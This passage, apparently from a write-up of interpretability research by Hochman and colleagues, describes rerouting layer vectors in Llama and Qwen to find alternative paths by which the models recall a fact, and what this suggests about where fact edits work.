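The second path produces the right answer while the layers it skips carry information about the wrong person. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the second also produced the right answer. These numbers are probably underestimates, because the search never reconsiders a jump and tries only two limits on where a path can end.

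A layer can therefore be essential to one path without being essential to the model. Skipping further ahead at any step of the first path would lose the answer, but the second path can reach it through later layers. This could help explain an earlier finding that Hochman and colleagues discuss, that the best place to edit a fact is often not where other methods locate it. They suggest an edit works by changing a necessary step in the processing, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

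The experiment doesn't show that the model would switch to the second path on its own. The researchers rerouted the vectors, so some layers received inputs they would never get in an ordinary run. The second path's location also depended on which vectors the skipped layers received. When they received an earlier version of Merkel's vectors instead of Gates's, the average last layer moved from 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models normally use these later layers for the same purpose or whether the alternative paths are left over from training.
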